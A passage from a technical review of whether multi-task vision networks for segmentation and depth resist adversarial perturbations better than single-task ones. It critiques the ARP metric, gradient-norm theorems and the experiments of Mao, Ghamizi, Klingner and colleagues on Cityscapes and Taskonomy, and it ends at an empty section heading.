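Auto-SAGA, an attack designed for several separate networks, was also tested on this network and reached an ARP of 112.56. Adding DGBA's gradient balancing raised that to 119.22. So DGBA with APGD isn't the strongest joint attack even in this study, though balancing the gradients helped in both cases.

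### Why the depth-only attack has the highest average

The highest ARP in the table comes from an attack on only one of the three tasks. This has to do with how ARP is calculated. Zhang and colleagues measure segmentation by mIoU and pixel accuracy, which can't fall below zero, so segmentation can worsen by at most 100%. Their depth metrics include the absolute and relative errors, which have no upper limit, so a depth error that becomes five times as large counts as 400% worse. An attacker can therefore greatly raise the average by making the depth map extremely inaccurate.

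Zhang and colleagues separately measured a depth-only APGD attack on the fully shared network and found that it harmed the other two tasks, on average, 15% as much as it harmed depth. If the budget was the same, we can estimate from the ARP of 133.54 that depth worsened by about 308% and the other two tasks by about 46% on average.

The best fixed weights also favored depth. With APGD, the search selected 0.1 for segmentation, 0.1 for normals and 0.8 for depth on 23 of the 25 networks. That was the highest depth weight in the search, so the best "joint" attack on those networks was the closest available to a depth-only attack.

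The pattern is reversed on Tiny-Taskonomy, a smaller version of Taskonomy. Zhang and colleagues measure every task there by its loss, so segmentation has no ceiling of 100% either. Among the APGD attacks on the fully shared five-task network, the segmentation-only attack had the highest ARP (227.99), followed by Total (226.97). DGBA reached 192.85 and the depth-only attack 103.84. The images and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, but it shows that gradient dominance can raise the ARP when the dominant task is the one whose measured error grows most. DGBA reduces a task's weight as its loss rises, which limits that growth.

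ARP measures average damage, so a high ARP doesn't show that an attack damaged every task. To show that, a researcher has to report the damage to each task or to the least damaged task.

### Success on every target

Studies that attack several classifiers at once can measure this directly, because each classifier is either fooled or not. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) looked for single perturbations that fool four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their attack, TA-MOO, gives more weight to the classifiers it has not yet fooled. They recorded the average success rate over the four classifiers and the share of images on which one perturbation fooled all four.

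With one common choice of loss, the attack with equal weights had a slightly higher average success rate than TA-MOO (41.13% against 40.41%), but it fooled all four classifiers on fewer images (26.37% against 30.65%). The average alone therefore doesn't show which attack is better at fooling every classifier.

Bui and colleagues also found that standard multi-objective optimisation, a general method for balancing objectives, can produce a weaker attack than equal weights. With a cross-entropy loss, it fooled all four classifiers on 25.16% of images, compared with 28.21% for equal weights and 38.01% for TA-MOO. The standard method gave more than half of the total weight to one classifier whose gradients were much smaller than the others'. The task with the smallest gradient therefore dominated, whereas in a summed loss the task with the largest gradient does.

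These were separate classifiers, so the results may not apply to a multi-task network. TA-MOO also requires checking whether the attack has succeeded against each target, which for a depth map would again require a hand-picked threshold.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, jointly optimised camouflage patterns for the surface of a vehicle against several networks. They report patterns that deceived object detectors and segmentation models together, and patterns that deceived detectors and depth models together. But when they trained an earlier joint method against a set of very different detectors, its camouflage transferred to other detectors less well than camouflage from a method that used only one detector, which they attribute to conflicting gradients. The networks in this work are again separate, and a painted vehicle isn't limited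 to changes too small to notice, so the results are weak evidence about robustness within a budget such as 8/255.

### How a weak joint attack can mislead

A single-task network has only one loss, so an attacker doesn't have to balance several. Comparing it with a multi-task network under a poorly balanced joint attack gives the multi-task network an unfair advantage, even if both attacks have the same perturbation budget.

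The Taskonomy results of Ghamizi and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Under PGD, the network trained only for depth had a relative task vulnerability of 5.61. The network trained for segmentation and depth was slightly more vulnerable on depth, at 5.74, when the attacker targeted only depth. Under the joint attack, its value for depth was 1.99, which makes its depth estimation seem almost two-thirds less vulnerable than the single-task network's.

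Part of the difference between 1.99 and 5.74 may be real, because one perturbation has to attack two tasks at once. The rest comes from a bad choice of direction, which a better attack would avoid. Researchers can't separate the two causes from a result under Total alone, but they can get closer by running several joint attacks and keeping the strongest, and by also attacking each task on its own.

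## Does theory predict that more tasks make a network less vulnerable?

Mao and colleagues proved that the more tasks an attacker has to damage at once, the less vulnerable the network is. The theorem covers only these joint attacks, and part of the effect comes from averaging the losses.

### The gradient as a measure of vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the fact that a loss is almost linear over a small enough change to the image:

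L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g · δ, where g = ∂L/∂x

The attacker wants the permitted δ that makes g · δ largest. Under an l-infinity budget, that is the FGSM step, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is the l1 norm of g. Under an l2 budget, the best δ points in the same direction as g, and the loss rises by ε times the l2 norm. In general:

ΔL ≈ ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

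The l_q norm is the *dual* of the l_p norm that limits the attack. For the segmentation gradient in the four-pixel example, (8, 2, 1, 1), the l1 norm is 12 and the l2 norm is about 8.4, so a budget of 0.1 would raise the loss by about 1.2 under an l-infinity attack and 0.84 under an l2 attack.

This estimate is called the network's *first-order vulnerability*. To test it, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several methods and attacked them with PGD. The average gradient size almost determined each network's vulnerability, regardless of training method. Their attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), roughly a sixth of the common 8/255, so the approximation may be less accurate at the budgets used in most multi-task studies.

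They also warn that loss can change without a change in accuracy. Multiplying all of a classifier's weights by a constant leaves its decisions unchanged but alters the cross-entropy and its gradient. A smaller gradient can therefore come from a change of scale, with no gain in robustness.

### Deriving the theorem

Mao and colleagues apply this measure to a network with M tasks. They give every task a weight of 1/M, so the joint loss is the average of the task losses and the joint gradient G is the average of the task gradients:

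G = (1/M)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M)

They work with the l2 norm, which is its own dual. Squaring it gives one term for each task and one for each pair of tasks:

‖G‖² = (1/M²)(Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + 2 Σ gᵢ · gⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Now take the average over the images. Suppose every task's gradient has the same mean squared size σ², and every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, so that gᵢ · gⱼ averages ρσ². There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and each counts twice:

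E‖G‖² = (1/M²)(Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) = σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

Taking the root and multiplying by the budget gives the vulnerability:

E[ΔL] ≈ εσ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

The original theorem allows a different covariance for each pair, in which case ρ is the average correlation. The last step also uses the root mean square of the norm in place of its mean, which is somewhat lower if the norm varies a lot between images.

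The table shows the joint vulnerability as a fraction of its value for one task.

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With M uncorrelated tasks, vulnerability falls as 1/√M. Mao and colleagues remark that with infinitely many such tasks, no adversarial example could fool all of them. But they also accept that most vision tasks are correlated, and with correlation ρ, vulnerability can't fall below √ρ times its single-task value. At ρ = 0.5, four tasks provide most of the possible reduction, lowering vulnerability to 0.79 times its single-task value. Adding seven more lowers it only to 0.74.

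The theorem also applies to segmentation, with each output pixel as a separate task. Mao and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies, including the one by Arnab and colleagues, found segmentation networks more robust than classifiers. Correlation matters even more with so many tasks. If the gradients of all 231,200 pixels in a Cityscapes segmentation were uncorrelated, the vulnerability would be about 480 times smaller than for one pixel. An average correlation of only 0.01 would limit the reduction to a factor of 10.

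### What goes down, and what goes up

The 1/M in the joint loss has a large effect on the result. If we add the losses instead of averaging them, the gradient becomes M times as large and the formula changes to

E[ΔL] ≈ εσ √(M(1 + (M − 1)ρ))

For four uncorrelated tasks, the summed loss gives twice the single-task value, and the averaged loss gives half. Both values describe the same perturbation of the same network, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor and so point in the same direction.

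Adding uncorrelated tasks reduces the damage that a joint attack does to each task but increases the total damage. The best perturbation under an l2 budget of ε is εG/‖G‖, which raises the loss of task i by ε(gᵢ · G)/‖G‖, or ε‖G‖ averaged over the tasks. With four uncorrelated tasks, each loss rises by half as much as it would under an attack on that task alone, so the total damage is twice that of one such attack. For a driving network with uncorrelated segmentation and depth gradients, each loss rises by 71% of what a dedicated attack would achieve, for a total of 141%. This makes it harder for an attacker to get both outputs badly wrong, but an attacker who wants as much total damage as possible benefits from more tasks.

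A single-task attack follows gᵢ alone and raises that task's loss by ε‖gᵢ‖, regardless of how many other decoders the network has, so the theorem doesn't cover such attacks. Covering them would require a proof that training with additional tasks makes gᵢ smaller than in a single-task network, but the derivation doesn't involve training. It takes σ as given, and M is the number of tasks the attacker targets.

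Even for joint attacks, the theorem only compares attacks on more or fewer outputs of one network. To compare a multi-task network with a single-task one, we have to assume that the task gradients are the same size in both. The formula also has no term for how many layers the tasks share, although Zhang and colleagues found that networks that shared more layers were more vulnerable. Mao and colleagues report from experiments, not from the theorem, that multi-task networks also withstand single-task attacks better.

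### Do the assumptions hold?

Mao and colleagues assume that each task's gradient averages zero over the images "because the model is converged". But convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the network's parameters close to zero, and the attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, so convergence doesn't justify the assumption. The main formula doesn't need the assumption as long as ρ is defined by the average of gᵢ · gⱼ, as it is above. The assumption is needed only to conclude that ρ = 0 when tasks are independent. For example, if brightening the lower part of a street image tended to raise both the segmentation and depth losses, gᵢ · gⱼ would be positive on average even if the gradients were otherwise independent.

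The theorem also describes the gradients as independent and identically distributed but then allows them to be correlated, which is a contradiction if taken literally. The proof uses only the "identically distributed" part, in the sense that all tasks have gradients of the same size.

The assumption that the tasks' gradients are equal in size is much stronger, and it fails when one task's gradient dominates. For example, the table shows how much each loss rises per unit of an l2 budget when two tasks have uncorrelated gradients with norms of 10 and 1.

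| Attack | Large-gradient task | Small-gradient task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-gradient task only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Small-gradient task only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint | 9.95 | 0.10 | 5.02 |

The joint attack harms the first task almost as much as a dedicated attack does, and it barely affects the second. An auxiliary task with a small gradient would therefore barely protect a main task with a large gradient, even against a joint attack.

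Adding a task can also raise or lower the average. If we start with the large-gradient task and add the other, the vulnerability drops from 10 to 5.02, almost entirely because we now divide by two. If we start with the small-gradient task, it rises from 1 to 5.02. For two uncorrelated tasks, the average rises whenever the new task's gradient is more than √3, or about 1.7, times as large as the first one's. Changing the units of depth can be enough to push the ratio above √3.

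### Does the result survive an l-infinity attack?

Mao and colleagues set p = 2 in their proof "without loss of generality", but the proof does not cover the l-infinity attacks used in their own experiments, for which the relevant quantity is the l1 norm of the joint gradient. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only l2 attacks, and their own experiments confirmed the benefit only for l2 attacks. None of these papers derives the l-infinity case, so the calculation below is not a published result.

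This example uses two tasks whose gradients are equal in size and uncorrelated, so gᵢ · gⱼ = 0. The last two columns show the joint gradient's norm as a fraction of the gradient norm for one task.

| Segmentation gradient | Depth gradient | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the tasks depend on different pixels. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can use the first two pixels against the segmentation and the last two against the depth map. This harms each task as much as a separate attack would, so there is no protection. Under an l2 budget, the attacker would have to divide it between the two pairs.

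In the second row, both tasks depend on all four pixels. Their gradients agree on the first two and cancel completely on the last two. The reduction is then greater than the theorem predicts.

Large images may fall between these extremes. Suppose the tasks' gradient values at each pixel behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Averaging over M tasks gives another normal distribution with 1/√M of the spread, so the average absolute value and the l1 norm shrink by the same factor. The 1/√M rule therefore also holds for l-infinity attacks with such gradients, but not for all uncorrelated gradients.

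There is some evidence that real gradients are spread out in this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average l1 and l2 gradient norms of their CIFAR-10 networks were almost exactly proportional. They suggest this is because the gradient values behave like uncorrelated variables with zero mean and equal variance. But these networks were single-task classifiers of small images, and the ratio between the norms changed with image size. In a street scene, segmentation and depth could depend on partly different regions, which would bring the network closer to the first row of the table.

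### Mao and colleagues' test of the theory

Mao and colleagues checked their prediction by measuring the l2 norm of the joint gradient. They first took a segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes, chose random subsets of its output pixels, and averaged the results over 20 random samples. As they included more pixels, the norm shrank and the network's accuracy on the chosen pixels under FGSM and PGD attacks improved.

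The accuracy result is the stronger evidence, because dividing the loss by the number of pixels can't affect it. The gains were fastest when there were few pixels. Mao and colleagues say this is because 1/√M falls most steeply at the start and because a few random pixels tend to be far apart and weakly correlated. As pixels are added, more of them are neighbours, and their correlation slows the improvement. This pattern matches the formula well. However, the network stayed the same, so the test concerned the number of targets under attack and didn't involve training on extra tasks.

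To vary the number of tasks, they started with segmentation on Taskonomy and added depth, edges, keypoints, surface normals and reshading one at a time. The norm mostly fell, but it rose when they added depth. They attribute the rise to the depth output having no upper limit, which means its loss and gradient can be large. This matches the example with gradients of 10 and 1, and shows that the equal-size assumption failed on their own data.

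The falls in the joint gradient norm are harder to interpret. If the joint loss is an average, as in the theorem, adding a task with a gradient of zero would halve a one-task network's norm without making segmentation any harder to attack. A lower joint norm therefore doesn't prove that the tasks' gradients cancel each other out. Reporting each task's gradient norm alongside the joint norm would separate the effect of averaging from that of cancellation.

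### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed a different theorem, which focuses on what each task contributes. They define *marginal adversarial vulnerability* as the change in a network's vulnerability when the attacker adds one more task to the N tasks already under attack:

Δ_N = E[ΔL for N + 1 tasks] − E[ΔL for N tasks]

For tasks with equal weights, their first-order result is

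Δ_N ≤ ε(E‖g_N+1‖ + max E‖gᵢ‖)

where the maximum is taken over the first N tasks. In the general version, each norm is also multiplied by its task's weight and by a factor that depends on N. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the change depends on how vulnerable the new task is and how vulnerable the weakest existing task is, and that the number of tasks doesn't matter.

The inequality can't support all of this. It is an upper bound on the change in vulnerability, and its right-hand side is a sum of norms, which can't be negative. The inequality therefore holds even if vulnerability stays the same or falls sharply. For example, suppose a fifth task is added to four, all uncorrelated and with gradients of norm 1. According to the theorem of Mao and colleagues, the vulnerability falls from 0.50ε to 0.45ε. The new bound only rules out a rise of more than 2ε. Both theorems can therefore be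 true, and the new one doesn't show that extra tasks make a network more vulnerable.

A tighter bound follows from the same definitions. The joint gradient for N + 1 tasks consists of N parts of the old joint gradient G_N and one part of the new task's gradient, divided by N + 1. The norm of a sum can't exceed the sum of the norms, so

Δ_N ≤ ε(E‖g_N+1‖ − E‖G_N‖)/(N + 1)

This version, which is not in their paper, can be negative. In it, the averaged vulnerability can rise only if the new task's gradient is larger than the existing joint gradient, which supports the claim that adding a vulnerable task can do harm. But this version does depend on the number of tasks, since each new task has less influence when there are already many.

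The tighter bound also conflicts with their conclusion that new tasks are less likely to increase robustness when the existing ones are very vulnerable. A large existing gradient makes the average more likely to fall, as in the example where it fell from 10 to 5.02. The weakest task hardly improved in that example, so their conclusion makes more sense if it refers to damage to that task rather than to the average.

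To test their theorem, Ghamizi and colleagues trained one network on five tasks and added the tasks to the attack one by one. In the four sequences they show, vulnerability often rose, with segmentation contributing most. They define a joint attack as an attack on the summed loss. If they also measured vulnerability as a sum, the increases don't contradict Mao and colleagues, whose reasoning predicts that vulnerability measured this way grows as √M.

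Their figures also make it hard to say which task is most vulnerable. Under PGD, relative task vulnerability was 0.82 for the segmentation-only network and 5.61 for the depth-only network. Segmentation can still dominate the joint loss, because its effect there depends on the absolute rise in cross-entropy. In Mao and colleagues' test, depth stood out. A rule to avoid vulnerable tasks is useful only once engineers have chosen a scale for comparing them.

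### Theory since 2023

Some later work drops the assumption of equal gradients. Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, consider two tasks with weights w₁ and w₂ and gradient sizes σ₁ and σ₂. Their theorem gives the joint vulnerability as proportional to

√(1 + 2w₁w₂Cov(g₁, g₂)/(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²))

This form shows that conflicting gradients, which have a negative covariance, lower the vulnerability. But the omitted "constant" is ε√(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²), which depends on the weights and gradient sizes. For two uncorrelated tasks with weights of ½, the printed expression equals 1 whether the gradients have norms of 1 and 1 or 10 and 1. Restoring the missing factor gives 0.71ε and 5.02ε, respectively. The short form is suitable only for studying covariance while the weights and gradient sizes stay fixed.

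They also looked for gradient properties that correlate with robust accuracy. One measure combines the angle φ between two task gradients with their relative size:

ξ = (1 − cos² φ)‖g₁ − g₂‖²/‖g₁ + g₂‖²

The correlation between ξ and robust accuracy was −0.86 for adversarially trained networks and −0.45 for networks with ordinary training. They interpret this as a sign that a flatter loss makes a network more robust. But the correlation does not clearly support their theorem. When the gradients are equal in size, ξ simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is largest when the gradients point in opposite directions. The theorem predicts that such networks are the hardest to attack jointly, but higher ξ went with lower robustness. Differences in gradient size could explain the mismatch, or robust accuracy may depend mostly on something the theorem leaves out.

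Other recent theory addresses different problems, sometimes also under the name of adversarial robustness. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Representation Learning* develops bounds that largely separate the complexity of the attack from that of the set of functions the network can learn. Such bounds concern how well a robust representation can be learned from limited data, and don't compare the input gradients of multi-task and single-task networks. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) surveys results on adversarial robustness, but these deal with corrupted datasets. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) covers training when some entire tasks are contaminated or don't fit the shared representation. In both cases the problem is in the training data, not in the images given to the trained network.

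Extra tasks could also do harm. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) calls the literature on robustness mixed and cites researchers who argue that multi-task networks may be more likely to select non-causal features, which merely happen to accompany the right answer. In a driving network, for example, the segmentation decoder can use any feature the encoder has learned for depth. If one of these happens to coincide with pavements in the training images, the decoder may come to depend on it, which would give an attacker another feature to manipulate. The gradient theorems can't rule this out, because they take each gᵢ as given and don't cover how training with a second task changes it.

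## Which experiments found multi-task networks harder to fool?

Mao and colleagues ran the first large comparison and found that multi-task networks withstood both joint and single-task attacks better than single-task networks did, though the gains on street images were very small. Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt reported a much larger gain in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation* (2020), but their multi-task network also trained on many more images than the baseline.

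### The networks and the attacks

For Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues used two dilated residual networks (DRNs), the larger DRN-105 for joint attacks and the smaller DRN-22 for single-task attacks. For Taskonomy, they used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, as the shared encoder. They used the "tiny" version of Taskonomy, which has 9,464 images from 1,500 rooms, and split it by room so that the test images showed only rooms absent from the training data.

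All tasks had equal weights in the networks used for joint attacks, while the networks used for single-task attacks had auxiliary task weights ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001.

All attacks limited the perturbation's l-infinity norm. Besides FGSM and PGD, the experiments used the momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds momentum to an iterative attack so that it is less likely to get stuck, and Houdini, which is designed to lower the mIoU. The mIoU changes only when a pixel's predicted label flips, so it has no useful gradient, and Houdini raises a smooth surrogate loss instead.

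### Joint attacks

Mao and colleagues trained DRN-105 networks on segmentation alone, on depth alone, on both, and on both plus reconstruction of the input image. They then used PGD to attack all of each network's tasks at once.

| | One task | Segmentation and depth | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU, clean | 44.77 | 46.53 | 45.82 |
| Segmentation mIoU, attacked | 15.75 | 16.01 | 16.36 |
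| Depth error, clean | 1.82 | 1.78 | 1.96 |
| Depth error, attacked | 6.81 | 6.08 | 5.81 |

Depth estimation clearly improved, with error under attack 11% lower for the two-task network and 15% lower for the three-task network, although the three-task network was less accurate on clean images. Segmentation hardly improved. The two-task network was 1.76 points ahead of the single-task baseline before the attack and 0.26 points ahead under attack, so the attack lowered its score more than the baseline's.

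In one example image, the attacked single-task network labels the road as pavement, while the multi-task network still labels it correctly. The two networks' averages are too close for such images to be typical.

On Taskonomy, they attacked the series of networks they had used to measure the joint gradient, with one to six tasks, along with several smaller combinations. The gains were larger here, up to 7 points of mIoU for segmentation and up to 60% less error for other tasks. Multi-task networks beat the baseline under attack even in some cases where they were worse on clean images.

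There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, a joint attack on the summed loss can neglect some tasks, as the depth results of Ghamizi and colleagues showed. Second, the attacks were short. The number of PGD steps depended on the budget, with only five steps at ε = 4. In the Cityscapes tests below, going from 10 to 100 steps at the same budget lowered the baseline's mIoU by almost three points.

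### Attacks on one task in street images

When an attack targets only segmentation, any advantage of a multi-task network must come from what it learned in training. The table shows the segmentation mIoU of four DRN-22 networks at ε = 4. The auxiliary tasks had a weight of 0.001.

| Attack | Segmentation only | With depth | With reconstruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 48.61 | 49.61 | 48.19 |
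| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.28 | 26.79 | 26.71 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 13.64 | 14.76 | 14.48 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 10.51 | 11.22 | 11.52 |
| MIM, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.17 | 10.93 | 11.24 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 5.14 | 6.24 | 6.21 |

Under a 100-step PGD attack, the single-task network loses 79% of its mIoU and the best multi-task network loses 76%, which leaves both segmentations too inaccurate to use for driving.

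The network with both auxiliary tasks keeps a lead of 1.2 to 1.4 points under every iterative attack. More attack steps should have reduced that lead if it came only from slowing the attacker down. The lead does shrink for the network trained on segmentation and depth, the pair of tasks in the driving example. It falls from 0.60 points against 10 steps of PGD to 0.36 against 100 steps, and to 0.10 against Houdini, the strongest attack, which leaves very little protection for segmentation.

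The results for depth were better. After 100 steps of PGD, the depth-only network's error had risen from 1.80 to 10.80. With segmentation as an auxiliary task at a weight of 0.1, the error reached 9.69, or 10% lower. Under MIM, the error was 12.04 for the depth-only network and 10.72 with segmentation added. The advantage stayed between 10% and 13% under all the iterative attacks. But the errors were still rising between 50 and 100 steps, so these attacks had not yet found the worst perturbation.

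### The 110 pairs of indoor tasks

For Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues trained a network for every ordered pair of 11 tasks, with the first as the main task. They attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 4. They report that 90 of the 110 networks beat the single-task baseline under attack and 70 beat it on clean images, though the values in their tables give 88 and 65. Over all pairs, including those that got worse, the average improvement under attack was 10.23% and the median was about 7.6%.

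| Main task | Improved pairs (of 10) | Average change | Best auxiliary task | Worst auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 7 | +23.6% | Segmentation (+59.0%) | Reshading (−8.0%) |
| Euclidean depth | 9 | +22.6% | Curvature (+39.4%) | Reshading (−17.1%) |
| Curvature | 10 | +15.3% | 2D keypoints (+22.4%) | Euclidean depth (+2.8%) |
| Segmentation | 10 | +14.2% | Depth (+44.6%) | 3D keypoints (+3.1%) |
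| 3D keypoints | 6 | +8.8% | Segmentation (+37.7%) | 3D edges (−7.5%) |
| 2D edges | 10 | +8.4% | Depth (+12.3%) | Curvature (+5.4%) |
| 2D keypoints | 10 | +8.1% | Surface normals (+10.2%) | Reconstruction (+6.3%) |
| 3D edges | 8 | +4.3% | Reconstruction (+20.7%) | 3D keypoints (−6.3%) |
| Reshading | 8 | +4.1% | Segmentation (+15.7%) | Reconstruction (−5.4%) |
| Surface normals | 7 | +3.9% | Segmentation (+14.1%) | Depth (−4.8%) |
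| Reconstruction | 3 | −0.9% | Segmentation (+2.6%) | Surface normals (−5.1%) |

Segmentation was the most useful auxiliary task, helping all ten of the others by an average of 20%. Reconstruction came second at 18%, though it was the only task that got worse on average when it was the main task. Reshading and Euclidean depth helped least, at under 4% each.

Segmentation and depth helped each other a great deal on Taskonomy, where adding depth as an auxiliary task raised segmentation mIoU under attack from 13.36 to 19.32, a relative gain of 45%. On Cityscapes, a dataset of driving scenes, the same tasks and attack gave a rise from 10.49 to 10.95, a gain of only 4%. The two experiments used different images, networks and auxiliary weights (0.01 against 0.001), and any of these could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the Taskonomy result is a poor guide to how much a driving network would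 gain.

Some of the largest gains for depth are also less impressive than they look.

| Trained on | Clean depth error | Attacked depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 2.85 | 11.49 |
| Depth and segmentation | 2.73 | 4.71 |
| Depth and reconstruction | 3.17 | 4.98 |
| Depth and curvature | 4.69 | 5.04 |

The network with segmentation does better than the baseline both on clean images and under attack. The one with curvature has a clean error 64% higher than the baseline's, and the attack barely raises it. This could happen if the network's depth predictions depend only weakly on the image. Gradient masking could also explain it. For Euclidean depth, the baseline's printed error is lower under attack (4.85) than on clean images (6.37). A working attack would raise the error, so the two figures are probably in different units, which makes that row less reliable.

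The paper reports an average improvement of 4.7% in clean performance, but the absolute values in its appendix average out to almost no change, mainly because depth got much worse in several pairs.

The way Mao and colleagues chose the auxiliary weights also favours the multi-task networks. For every pair, they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy, but the baseline had only one attempt. If auxiliary tasks made no difference and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a single baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. The count of 88 is 15 above that figure, compared with 33 above the 55 expected by chance if each network had one attempt.

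The ten task pairs for each main task also share one single-task baseline. For 2D keypoints, all ten multi-task networks ended between 10.5 and 11.0 under attack, while the baseline ended at 11.7. Either any second task helps by about the same amount, or that baseline was an unlucky run. Training the baseline several times would have shown which explanation is right.

### Segmentation with self-supervised depth

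Klingner and colleagues wanted to make segmentation more robust without collecting depth labels, so they trained the depth decoder by *self-supervision* on unlabelled video. The network predicts the depth of a frame, and a second network predicts how the camera moved between that frame and its neighbours. Both predictions are used to project each pixel of a neighbouring frame to where it should appear in the current one. The loss measures how much the projected image differs from the real frame, and this difference is large if the depth is wrong.

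The segmentation labels came from 2,975 Cityscapes images and the video from KITTI, another driving dataset, with 28,937 training frames. Both tasks shared a ResNet-18 encoder, whose gradient was

g = (1 − λ) g_depth + λ g_seg

In their main robustness tests, Klingner and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so depth had nine times the weight of segmentation. After training, they discarded the depth decoder and attacked only the segmentation. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, gave the auxiliary task at most a tenth of the main task's weight.

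On clean Cityscapes images, the mIoU rose from 63.5 to 67.4. Because the two networks have different clean scores, the paper reports the share of its clean mIoU that each network keeps under attack. The table shows this share for FGSM, with the attack budget in pixel levels on a 0–255 scale.

| Budget | Segmentation only | With self-supervised depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.8% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 43.9% | 59.9% |
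| 4 | 29.6% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 9.6% | 31.9% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 14.5% |

At a budget of 4, these shares correspond to an mIoU of about 19 for the single-task network and 35 for the multi-task one. In the DRN-22 tests on the same dataset, the network trained on segmentation alone and the one trained on segmentation and depth showed no difference under FGSM at this budget.

The multi-task network also did better against PGD, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Klingner and colleagues scaled all perturbations to the same average strength, which makes noise and attacks comparable. Deliberate perturbations were still far more harmful than random ones. At a strength of 4, the multi-task network kept 87.5% of its mIoU under Gaussian noise and 52.2% under FGSM.

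The comparison has a serious confound, because the multi-task encoder processed nearly 29,000 extra street images during training. One of Klingner and colleagues' tests suggests that this matters. With λ = 1, no depth gradient reaches the encoder, so the second task can't train it. But the KITTI images still pass through the encoder and affect its *batch normalisation*, the layers that rescale features using averages over the training images. This network also segmented clean images better than the baseline. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes at least partly from the variety of the data.

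Further attacks on networks trained with λ = 0.3 and 0.6 showed that the gain in robustness on Cityscapes depended little on λ. If learning depth were the main cause, I would expect the weight of the depth task to matter more. Attacking the λ = 1 network would test this more directly.

### Possible causes

The theorem's explanation, that the tasks' gradients cancel, applies only to joint attacks. The single-task results must have another cause, possibly regularisation. An extra loss restricts which features the encoder can learn, and this might make the main task less sensitive to small changes in the image. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising the size of the input gradient made networks more robust. But they report only the norm of the joint gradient, not the main task's own, so they don't show that auxiliary tasks reduce the main task's sensitivity. Strong regularisation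 also seems unlikely on Cityscapes, where the task weight was 0.001, unless the auxiliary losses were very large.

The auxiliary task may also give the encoder richer features. To estimate depth, for instance, a network has to learn something about the layout of a street, and this could make its segmentation less dependent on fine texture. Segmentation was useful for all ten other Taskonomy tasks, which fits this idea. Reconstruction was also useful, which fits less well, because a network can copy an image without learning what is in it. Neither study examined the features directly, and in Klingner and colleagues' study the additional images, rather than the depth task, could have enriched them.

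### Later evidence

Few independent experiments appear to have confirmed that normally trained multi-task networks are harder to fool. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues still listed the robustness of multi-task networks to single-task attacks as an open question. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the positive effects "quite well-explored", but it says this in a review of earlier work, and its own contribution is a way to detect attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues found in their replication that adding tasks doesn't guarantee any improvement.

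Other positive results come from methods that combine extra tasks with another defence, so it is hard to tell what the tasks contributed. *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Defined Tasks for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Networks* (2024) builds auxiliary tasks from a dataset's existing labels. For example, an engineer could group a classifier's classes into vehicles and animals and train a second decoder to tell the groups apart. The method improved robustness on five datasets, but it also hides the auxiliary tasks from the attacker, and the paper lists adversarial training among its keywords. *Using Mutliple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* uses several self-supervised tasks to alter the input image and restore structure that an attack has disturbed. This defence outperformed a similar one that used a single self-supervised task, but that result does not compare multi-task with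 single-task training.

Repeated training runs would help most, because the multi-task advantage for segmentation on Cityscapes is only about one point of mIoU, and Mao and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs of the same network. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* compares single-task and multi-task networks on corrupted Cityscapes images this way, averaging each result over three runs, but it doesn't test deliberate attacks.

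Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combined several new, stronger attacks designed for segmentation and found that earlier ones "severely overestimate the robustness" of segmentation networks. Both studies from 2020 used these earlier kinds of attack. Klingner and colleagues' most detailed results, which also show the largest gains, come from FGSM, a single-step attack.

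## Which experiments found that extra tasks give no reliable protection?

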